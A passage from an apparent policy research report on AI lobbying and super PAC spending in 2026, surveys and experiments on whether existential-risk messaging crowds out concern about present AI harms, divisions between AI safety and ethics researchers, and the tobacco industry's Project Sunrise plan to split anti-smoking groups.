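Other filers disclose much less. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists $890,000 and the topics "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". It names no bill, although the Act calls for bill numbers "to the maximum extent practicable". Funders in the safety camp can disclose just as little. Legis1 found two second-quarter reports from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, each for $110,000 with no subject given. The foundation behind the fund also works on global health and animal welfare,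 so the money may have had nothing to do with AI.

### Lobbying totals in 2026

Meta spent more on federal lobbying from July to September than any other big technology company, according to Semafor's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). AI developers spend less, but their spending is growing faster. POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, found in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more in that quarter than a year earlier.

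| Who | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | July–September | $5.9 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July–September | About $7.5 million |
| Anthropic | April–June | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | April–June | $1.2 million |
| Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together | April–June | More than $226,000 a day |
| Eleven technology companies and their trade associations | January–March | $20 million |
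| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | April–June | $110,000 in each of two reports |

The per-day figure comes from Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns against money in politics. The group also counted 324 lobbyists working for those six companies, about three for every five members of Congress. The $20 million figure comes from Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

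These totals overstate what companies spend on AI rules, because they cover every subject the companies lobby on. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) noted that Microsoft's lobbying also covered taxes and software patents, and that Meta's covered encryption. Even Anthropic, which sells only AI, had other reasons to lobby. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company in June, which took its models offline and led to hurried negotiations.

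Counts of lobbyists have the same problem. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on AI issues in 2025. The consumer advocacy group counted anyone whose report mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centers. A hospital's lobbyist who raised AI once among many subjects would count as much as someone who lobbied only on AI.

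The ethics camp hardly appears in the records. Gage credits it with influence but no political spending. Many of its research institutes are charities, which under American tax law may lobby only to a limited extent and may not back candidates. The same law applies to charities in the safety camp, but its donors can also give to other kinds of organization.

### Who paid for the election campaigns

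The investors' largest sums went into elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025, wants a single federal law to override state AI rules. Andreessen Horowitz's two founders gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman together gave another $25 million. The network backs Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

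Three groups of committees on the other side spent money. Public First, which appeared a few months later, wants binding rules for frontier developers and also has one committee for each party. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI workers and teachers' unions, and combines safety rules with workers' rights. Tomorrow Together, whose leaders include a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, attacks Republicans over AI.

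Gage reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by November 6, 2026. The Leading the Future side spent $27.9 million, and the committees favoring regulation spent $44.4 million. About two weeks before the election, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That was a fair description of lobbying, but among these super PACs the side favoring regulation spent more.

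The $72.3 million comes from a tracker run by Transformer. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that it draws only on FEC data, so it leaves out state races, which AI super PACs also entered. Other counts differ because they measure other things:

- Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put gifts from AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million by late September. This includes gifts to "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without naming their donors.
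- Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) followed 17 committees that had raised over $237 million by June 12 and spent $54 million.
- Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, cited $107 million raised and $55.5 million spent on federal races by August.

Committees' own announcements can also mislead. In April, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026), which is more than Jenkins's figure for all AI-focused committees four months later. An announced total can include pledges and money for affiliated nonprofits, which super PAC reports don't show.

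### Where the trail stops

Donors can keep their names out of FEC reports by giving to a nonprofit, which then gives to a super PAC. The super PAC reports the nonprofit as its donor. Citation Needed, which tracks technology companies' political money, describes networks of committees that pass funds among themselves until the original source is hard to see.

Both sides have arrangements like this. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) and Gage report that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First committees, on the condition that none of it go to elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that Public First Action nevertheless passed nearly $10 million to a super PAC in one reporting period. That can be consistent with Anthropic's condition if the $10 million came from other donors, but the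 public doesn't know who they were. Having $40 million for its other work can also let the nonprofit spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

On the industry side, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation. If a committee pays a shell company that then pays others, the public record may show only the payment to the shell. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

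Filing deadlines also hide late donors. Super PACs report their ads within a day or two during the last weeks of a campaign, but they didn't have to name anyone who gave after October 14 until December 3, a month after the vote. MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which the pro-Trump super PAC filed that evening, shows $170.7 million in spending between October 15 and November 23, over a third of its total for the year. For the AI committees, the December reports matter mainly for the names of late donors and for costs other than ads, because the November total already includes the ads.

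The ads don't show much about framing either. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. One Think Big ad praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", while an ad for the Texas Republican Chris Gober called him a "MAGA warrior". Neither slogan is about AI. American Mission, Think Big's Republican counterpart, spent about $372,000 on television for Gober. Committees on both sides of the AI fight also have generic names, such as Jobs and Democracy PAC (Texas Tribune, 2026). Ads like these can help elect the industry's allies to Congress without splitting anyone over how to regulate AI, so despite their divisive language they aren't wedge framings in this report's sense.

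### The Bores race

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had written a state AI regulation bill, ran in the Democratic primary for the 12th Congressional District. Sledge found that the Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $50.7 million on all the year's primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores.

AI money went to both sides of the race. Shortly before the vote, the technology writer Molly White counted nearly $10 million from two AI super PACs, $6.3 million of it from Think Big. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) gives the industry side's final total as $8.2 million. If that figure and Sledge's total cover the same spending, about $13 million went to help Bores, but he lost to Micah Lasher in June.

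Leading the Future got the result it wanted in the race but little else. Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, and Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". A super PAC can still gain from a race like this if other legislators conclude that writing an AI bill will end their careers. Leading the Future followed the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that punished candidates who wanted stricter rules. Nobody has shown that legislators drew that conclusion from Bores's race, and several members of Congress were negotiating AI bills that summer.

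### Results in a Democratic year

Leading the Future pulled back after the primary season. It reported no new donations from July to September, and Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected, according to Hashim and Irwin. By Sledge's count, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future also supported some of its opponents on policy, spending $200,000 to back Representative Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

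| Network | General election results |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lost all three competitive races it chose; won in safe seats and in Florida's 25th district |
| Public First | Four Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047; four Republicans lost; one Republican senator won |
| Tomorrow Together | All six candidates it opposed lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | All five candidates it opposed lost |

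The groups in the last two rows opposed ten people, nine of them Republicans, and all ten lost. The rows add up to 11 because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Tomorrow Together spent $2.5 million on ads against Husted and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

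The wave was so strong that any group that mostly opposed Republicans was going to look effective. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) calculated the share of each group's money that had backed winners, which was 3% to 4% for the main Republican committees in House and Senate races and 91% to 100% for the main Democratic ones.

Public First is a better comparison because it gave to both parties for the same cause. The Democrats it backed won and the Republicans mostly lost, as they would have if AI had played no part. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed his Republican opponent. Moskowitz won, so party predicted the winner in that race better than support from either AI group did.

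The pro-regulation groups disagree about whether to take money from AI companies, but they don't seem to have worked against each other in the general election. None of the ten candidates the two Democratic-leaning groups opposed is on Gage's list of candidates backed by Public First, and Leading the Future backed two of the ten, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina.

### What lawsuits could reveal

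Lobbying and campaign filings would never have exposed Project Sunrise. Researchers know about the plan because lawsuits forced tobacco companies to hand over internal papers through discovery, in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other once a judge lets the case go ahead. Settlements with American states in 1998 then made the companies publish the papers.

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI made public years of emails among OpenAI's founders. They mostly concern who would control the organization and whether it would remain a nonprofit, and no plan to divide advocates of regulation has turned up in them. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode (formerly Encode Justice), which had co-sponsored SB 1047, said that OpenAI had used discovery in the same case to subpoena the group's documents about SB 53. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics.

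On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits want the companies to stop developing the most advanced models, citing California's laws against unfair business practices and warnings from the companies' own leaders. In early December, the case was three weeks old, and it was too soon for discovery to have produced anything.

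Even if a judge lets the nonprofits' lawsuit proceed, the companies' documents about lobbying will be harder to get than documents about the dangers of their products. The lawsuit is about what the companies build, so the nonprofits would have to show that political strategy is relevant to it. The companies could also object on free speech grounds. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the campaigners behind California's ban on same-sex marriage did not have to hand over their private strategy messages. A judge could also seal any documents the nonprofits do get. The tobacco industry's papers are public because the states had enough leverage to demand publication in a settlement.

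A government investigation has a similar limit. POGO mentions that the Federal Trade Commission recently sent civil subpoenas, but the commission generally keeps subpoenaed material confidential unless it goes to court.

Hashim and Irwin describe a suit that eight state attorneys general brought against OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. This suit is the closest match to the tobacco cases. The plaintiffs are again states, and consumer protection law is partly about whether a company's public statements match what it knows. OpenAI's child-safety policy work could therefore become relevant, including the Safe AI Coalition, which lawyers working for the company reportedly founded without telling the groups that joined. Internal documents about the Safe AI Coalition could show whether OpenAI meant to split child-safety groups from other supporters of regulation or only wanted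 their endorsements.

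## Surveys, experiments and network studies: does concern about one risk crowd out another?

Lobbying and campaign filings record spending but show almost nothing about whether it changed anyone's mind. Surveys and experiments are better at measuring that. Much of the quarrel between the ethics and safety camps also rests on the assumption that concern about extinction comes at the expense of concern about discrimination, which surveys and experiments can test.

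### The distraction argument

*Nature* published a well-known version of this claim in a 2023 editorial. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a philosophical reply, the editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected such claims from newspapers and blogs and restated them as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction attracts investment and gives technology executives a leading part in policy debates, as Bristow and colleagues also suggested, and that it leads companies and politicians to focus on future AI. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today.

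For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would detract from work on present harms. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm about extinction. On legislation, they noted that Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes. Interest in AI ethics, judging by Google searches, held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased, and organizations in the field kept receiving funding.

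They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but allow for some distraction because the two kinds of risk can call for different work. Someone worried about bias might want to clean up a model's training data, which might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

This evidence counts strongly against the claim that talk of extinction has driven out everything else, but less strongly against the claim that it has drawn some support away from other concerns. Ethics groups kept their funding, but nobody knows how much they would have received if donors had never heard of extinction risk. Co-author Risto Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so the institute's critics may want evidence from someone else.

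### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to pick out a convenient result afterward.

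Hoes and Gilardi divided people into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read five about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in tone.

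People then rated existential risks, present risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked about likelihood (within ten years) and impact separately. In Study 3, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks effects that were clearly significant after correcting for the number of tests.

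| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | not asked | not asked | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 1–10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
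| Likelihood of present harm | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because with 69 hypotheses and the usual 5% threshold, about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The three effects that clearly remain significant after the correction are all increases. Reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing extinction and, in the first study, slightly more capable of causing present harm.

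The only result that favors the distraction argument is a 0.42-point drop in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened. The drop just misses significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The effect could be real, since a biased hiring program may look minor next to human extinction. But Study 3 put the question to more people and found a small, statistically insignificant rise. Its published p-value implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as Study 2's is unlikely. People in Study 3 also rated every statement, while those in Study 2 rated only one for each kind of risk.

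People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. They rated the impact of the two about equally. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

The experiments measured opinion after one reading of five headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. A more serious limit is that respondents didn't have to choose between risks. Someone can rate both bias and extinction a nine, so the ratings don't show what that person would give up to prevent either. Hoes and Gilardi didn't study legislators, editors or funders, who do have to choose, because a committee has a limited number of hearing days and a foundation has a limited budget.

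*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the dispute, leaves open whether talk of extinction affects agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Critics of Open Philanthropy's fellows in Congress made a similar claim about institutions, so an experiment on the public can't settle it.

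### What people pick when they have to choose

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out which messages about AI would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans short messages, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and the least compelling. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each, and each person answered 15 of these questions. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, so they can't rate all of them highly.

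Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

This ranking doesn't show crowding out, because one of the six themes would finish last even if everyone cared a great deal about all of them. Each theme was also tested with only three sentences. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health, and three different sentences on extinction might have done better. The ranking also doesn't separate the two camps neatly. Weapons of mass destruction are a safety-camp concern, and messages about them appealed most to Trump voters and the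 oldest respondents.

Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates who worry about extinction, which makes their finding that it was the weakest theme more credible. They propose to campaign on jobs and children and use the support to win testing before release, independent audits, liability and transparency rules, which would also help against catastrophic risks. Most of these measures are on Arnold and Toner's list of common ground. They admit that such a campaign could go no further than parental controls or age limits. Another problem, suggested by their focus groups, is that people who fear for their jobs often think it is up to them to retrain and rarely connect the fear to politics.

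People may agree on AI rules without agreeing about the risks. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes a dial test, in which people register their reactions moment by moment as they listen. In the first round, respondents supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic AI risks. The test was less successful at making them worry. It used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. An argument for a rule can therefore divide people who agree on the rule, which suggests that the safety camp's choice of messengers could cause a split without help from industry.

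An older survey also found that worries about AI tend to go together. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 American voters and 120 AI experts to rate 18 risks. Both groups thought existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging. Voters who thought a catastrophe likely also tended to think a financial meltdown likely, whereas if people had a fixed amount of worry, one estimate should fall as the other rises. Some of the link may come from people who give everything high ratings. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on Hoes and Gilardi's result, goes further and argues that people should generally assume that claims that one AI worry distracts from another are false.

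### Safety, innovation and China

The largest recent experiment relevant to the innovation-versus-caution framing is about what people want from regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and war, and chose one from each pair.

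The researchers randomly varied whether each proposal aimed at people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote it, and whether its rules were national or international. This design, known as a conjoint experiment, let them work out how much each feature added to a proposal's chances.

Safety proposals won 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, about four times the gap for either of the other features. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, which shrinks the measured gap. Where the aims differed, safety proposals won an estimated 60% of choices. The preference for safety was significant in every country except China, and it didn't depend on whether people were on the left or the right. It was weaker among people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs. Many legislators, editors and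 foundation officers belong to that group, so the innovation framing may work better on them than on the public.

It might also work on some of the people behind the 40%. Even the less popular features got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so many of these people favor regulation but want it to promote innovation. But Lundgren and Tallberg varied the content of proposals, whereas a wedge framing changes only the argument about a proposal, so their experiment can't show whether that argument would turn someone against a safety bill they already support.

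Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if America might lose its lead to China. Republicans were less supportive, but more of them favored regulation on those terms than opposed it.

Voters do care about the AI race. In an earlier Change Research poll, a majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that Americans care strongly about their edge over China. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 43% of adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, while 22% thought it not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it important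 (54% to 34%).

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, tested some of the industry's arguments on voters without revealing who had made them. They work with the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption. About 35% of voters agreed with David Sacks that America should clear away red tape to help its companies win, and 21% disagreed. The remaining 44% or so did neither, and a campaign would presumably aim at them. Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation had less support, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that the builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment".

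Most polls on regulation itself point the same way:

- Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported a Fox News poll in which 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.
- Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* gives the result of a November 2025 poll on adding preemption to the annual defense bill.
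- AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* found that 55% of voters in battleground Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks, against 19% who were more excited about its potential for growth.
- Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a poll that a coalition of artists and other creative workers had commissioned.

Interested groups paid for several of these polls, but the Fox News result suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on who pays. The preemption poll is the most useful for studying wedges because its question was about a specific measure instead of regulation in general.

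None of these polls is a randomized test of the China framing. In such a test, researchers would describe a rule to everyone, tell a random half that it would help China, and compare support in the two halves. There appears to be no published test of this kind from 2025 or 2026.

The nearest experiment is much older and concerns military policy. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a survey that Zhang and Dafoe published in 2019, gave random groups of Americans different short articles about an AI arms race. An article urging heavy investment to stay ahead of China barely changed opinions. One quoting Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war cut agreement with more military investment by 27%. Support for investment and support for cooperation with China were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, so many people wanted both. This is weak evidence about regulation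 today, since Chinese AI was far less prominent in American politics then.

There appears to be no randomized test for open versus closed models, and Lundgren and Tallberg didn't include weight release among their features. Public opinion may not have mattered much to SB 1047, which legislators, companies and researchers fought over.

### Researchers who rarely write together

Surveys of the public reveal little about these smaller groups, but researchers leave records of whom they work with. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms. A language model then checked whether the papers with at least one of these terms were relevant, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. A paper with only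 safety terms counted as safety, one with only ethics terms as ethics, and the remaining 9.5% as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller then measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of co-authorship ties that join two people from the same camp. The share was 83.1%. It would be about 50% if two camps of equal size chose co-authors at random.

Real networks aren't random, because people work with colleagues and some write far more than others. Roytburg and Miller therefore compared theirs with two kinds of scrambled network. One kept every tie but assigned the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random. The other kept each person's number of ties but changed whom they were tied to. The homophily they observed was much higher than in either.

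They also found that chains of up to five co-authorship ties could connect 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. The gap between the camps is real, but it looks more modest by this measure.

The evidence that contact between the ethics and safety camps depends on very few people is weaker. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors from one camp to the other and found that 88.1% of them ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. (They wrote "5% of papers" in the abstract, but the results are for authors.) The figure was still 86.4% when camp labels were random and 77.0% when co-author ties were rewired. Prolific authors are central to any co-authorship network, so most of the concentration has nothing to do with the split between ethics and safety.

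The 83.1% figure depends on how Roytburg and Miller sorted people. They dropped everyone with only one paper, 78% of the authors, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyze. Of the remaining 4,564, 51% had mixed records. The published homophily figures (83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics) fit together exactly if the calculation used only two groups, safety and ethics. But a joint paper counts in both people's records, so someone with only safety papers can't have written one with someone who has only ethics papers. Ties between the camps must therefore involve people with mixed records, whom Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned to one camp or the other. If so, the division is less sharp than 83.1% suggests, because about half of the regular authors have worked on both camps' subjects, or at least used both vocabularies.

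Keywords are also a crude way to identify a camp. A study of racial bias that borrows a safety researcher's methods could count as ethics, safety or mixed, depending on its wording. Roytburg and Miller checked their keywords against 225 hand-labeled examples, but they acknowledge that defining the fields differently could change the numbers. They also left out journals, preprints and company reports.

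Even a perfect measure of co-authorship wouldn't measure political opposition. A surgeon and an economist who never write a paper together may both want higher tobacco taxes. The ethics and safety camps both backed the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order during the years this network covers. A map of which organizations argue for which policies would address the question more directly, and researchers have studied Scotland's e-cigarette debate this way.

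The separation between expert communities may still make a coalition easier to split. Members of the public can worry about several risks at once and support the same rule for different reasons, but a legislator who wants expert advice is likely to hear from two communities that mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller think this division already shows in policy documents. They say the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 concentrated on technical control and existential risk and largely neglected bias, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics covers fairness but not long-term catastrophic risk. Two documents aren't enough to establish that one concern displaced the other. But if professionals are more divided than voters, anyone who wanted to split the pro-regulation coalition would do better to target a few dozen organizations than the electorate.

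## Tobacco: company documents that planned a split

In the 1990s, Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, planned to divide anti-smoking groups. Lawsuits brought the plan, called Project Sunrise, to light. The company's internal memos are better evidence of what it intended than of what it achieved. No comparable papers have come out of an AI company.

### Project Sunrise

The company began Project Sunrise in 1995, when the industry was under pressure, and planned to continue it until 2006. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had said in 1994 that it might regulate nicotine as a drug, and states were suing the industry for the cost of treating smokers. Smoking was also becoming less socially acceptable, and the company warned in a 1995 presentation that this "may prove our biggest challenge".

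Researchers later reconstructed the project from about 600 internal documents. One part, "Fair Play", was meant to weaken the tobacco control movement, which the planners thought drew its strength from funding, credibility and unity. In January 1996 Joshua Slavitt, the company's policy issues director, proposed a four-part campaign. The researchers found much better evidence that the company carried out some parts than others.

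| Part of the plan | What the company intended | What the researchers could show it did |
|---|---|---|
| Research the opponents | Build a database of groups, leaders and funders, and rank the groups from "moderate" to "extreme" | Consultants collected the material from 1997 to 1999, and the company built the database |
| Befriend "moderates" | Work with them on youth smoking | It approached several groups; the youth organization 4-H took its money, but many local clubs refused, and a major health foundation declined to meet |
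| Cut their funding | Encourage hearings and lawsuits, and get other causes to compete for the money | Little; a smokers' group created for the company sued a cancer institute, and its consultants doubted they could cut federal funds |
| Damage their credibility | Present them as greedy and extreme | Mostly more plans; a search of newspapers found none of the articles it had drafted |

In a 1996 company document quoted in TobaccoTactics' *Project Sunrise*, the planners also proposed to "drive a wedge between anti-groups" by encouraging a debate over youth smoking versus prohibition. Almost everyone in the movement wanted to keep cigarettes away from children, but some accepted that the industry would survive and others hoped to shrink it or close it down.

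Slavitt suggested that Philip Morris offer to fund groups working on laws against selling cigarettes to minors. If a group accepted, the company could advertise the partnership as proof that it was reasonable. If the group refused, the company could question whether its real aim was prohibition. The company also expected other campaigners to attack any group that accepted, and it planned to collect their past statements to use in its response. The company would lose little by making the offer, because research has found that such laws don't reduce youth smoking.

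An executive told the board that groups labeled extreme would have to spend money defending themselves. According to another document, the quarrel was meant to keep campaigners away from their legislative agenda.

The company planned and paid for this wedge framing, but it did not create the disagreement. Slavitt wrote of a chance to "exacerbate philosophical schisms" that he could already see.

The researchers could not measure what Sunrise did to the movement. They found that the share of Americans with a favorable view of Philip Morris rose from 23% in 1999 to 39% a year later, but many other things could explain the rise. The company's clearest success in building a relationship was with 4-H, which was not an anti-smoking group. The last documents that mention Sunrise by name date from 2000. By then executives knew that the public might read their memos, so the lack of later mentions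 doesn't show that the project had ended.

### The secret talks of 1997

The tobacco control movement's worst split came while Philip Morris's consultants were still compiling their database. The researchers do not attribute it to Sunrise, and both sides had strong reasons of their own.

On April 3, 1997, the heads of Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds met secretly with trial lawyers and state attorneys general at a hotel in Virginia to discuss settling the states' lawsuits. Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, who had fought the industry for years, was there because the White House had insisted that someone represent public health. In a 1998 Frontline interview, he said he had expected the talks to collapse in an afternoon. But the companies' lawyers offered to change almost everything about how they did business, provided they never had to face another lawsuit.

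Myers said he told the heads of several large health charities that night, and that they hoped he would continue while they decided whether to send anyone else. Most of the movement did not know about the talks until they became public less than two weeks later.

The June 20 deal would have cost the industry $368 billion over 25 years. The companies accepted some FDA regulation and limits on advertising. In return they wanted protection from class actions and from punitive damages for past conduct, which only Congress could give them. Myers did not sign the agreement. He called it flawed but the best opportunity for change the country had ever had.

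Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001) describes two groups of opponents. One followed Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, who had published thousands of pages of leaked industry documents. In Frontline's *Dr. Stanton Glantz*, he argued that the industry had the most power in Congress, and that campaigners should keep fighting in courts and towns, where they had been winning. The other group, which included former surgeon general C. Everett Koop and former FDA commissioner David Kessler, thought Congress could pass a good law but wanted much tougher terms.

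Glantz also thought the companies would pay too little. He estimated that smoking cost the country $100 billion to $110 billion a year in health care and lost wages. The deal would bring in about $12 billion a year, which he counted as only $5 billion, or five cents on the dollar, because the companies could deduct it from their taxes. He exaggerated the tax effect. At the 35% federal corporate rate of the time, the companies would still have paid nearly $8 billion, though that was only seven to eight cents on the dollar.

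Myers answered that the lawsuits could fail and that most of the attorneys general would eventually settle. Courts were also unlikely to order changes as sweeping as a law could make.

Activists picketed Myers's office with flyers that accused him of selling out public health, and they suggested that his group expected to make millions from the deal. The deal set aside $500 million a year for anti-smoking campaigns by an independent nonprofit. Myers admitted that he had written that clause but said his group would not take any of the money.

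### Reunited, and then defeated

The health groups largely ended their dispute on February 17, 1998. California Healthline's *SETTLEMENT* reports that twenty of them, including Myers's, sent congressional leaders a letter opposing immunity for "past, present or future misdeeds", and that Koop and Kessler joined them. An industry spokesman replied that the limits on lawsuits were essential to any comprehensive law. One of the industry's lawyers said the companies would never voluntarily restrict their advertising without those limits.

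Senator John McCain of Arizona then took a bill through his committee by 19 to 1. Time's *Up in Smoke* reported that the bill raised the cost to $516 billion and added penalties if teenage smoking didn't fall. It also gave the companies much less protection from lawsuits than the 1997 deal had. The companies withdrew their support and spent $40 million on advertisements that presented the bill as a tax increase, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Back to Court Cases on Tobacco*. The bill would have added $1.10 to the price of a pack, but a senator from Nebraska pointed out in the Congressional Record (1998) that the companies' own offer would have added about 62 cents.

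On June 17, supporters of the McCain bill tried to end debate and won the vote 57 to 42 (Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 459*), but fell short of the 60 votes they needed.

That November, 46 states settled their lawsuits without Congress. The companies agreed to pay about $200 billion and accept some limits on marketing, but the settlement gave the FDA no role, as Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* noted. It also gave the companies no protection from suits by smokers.

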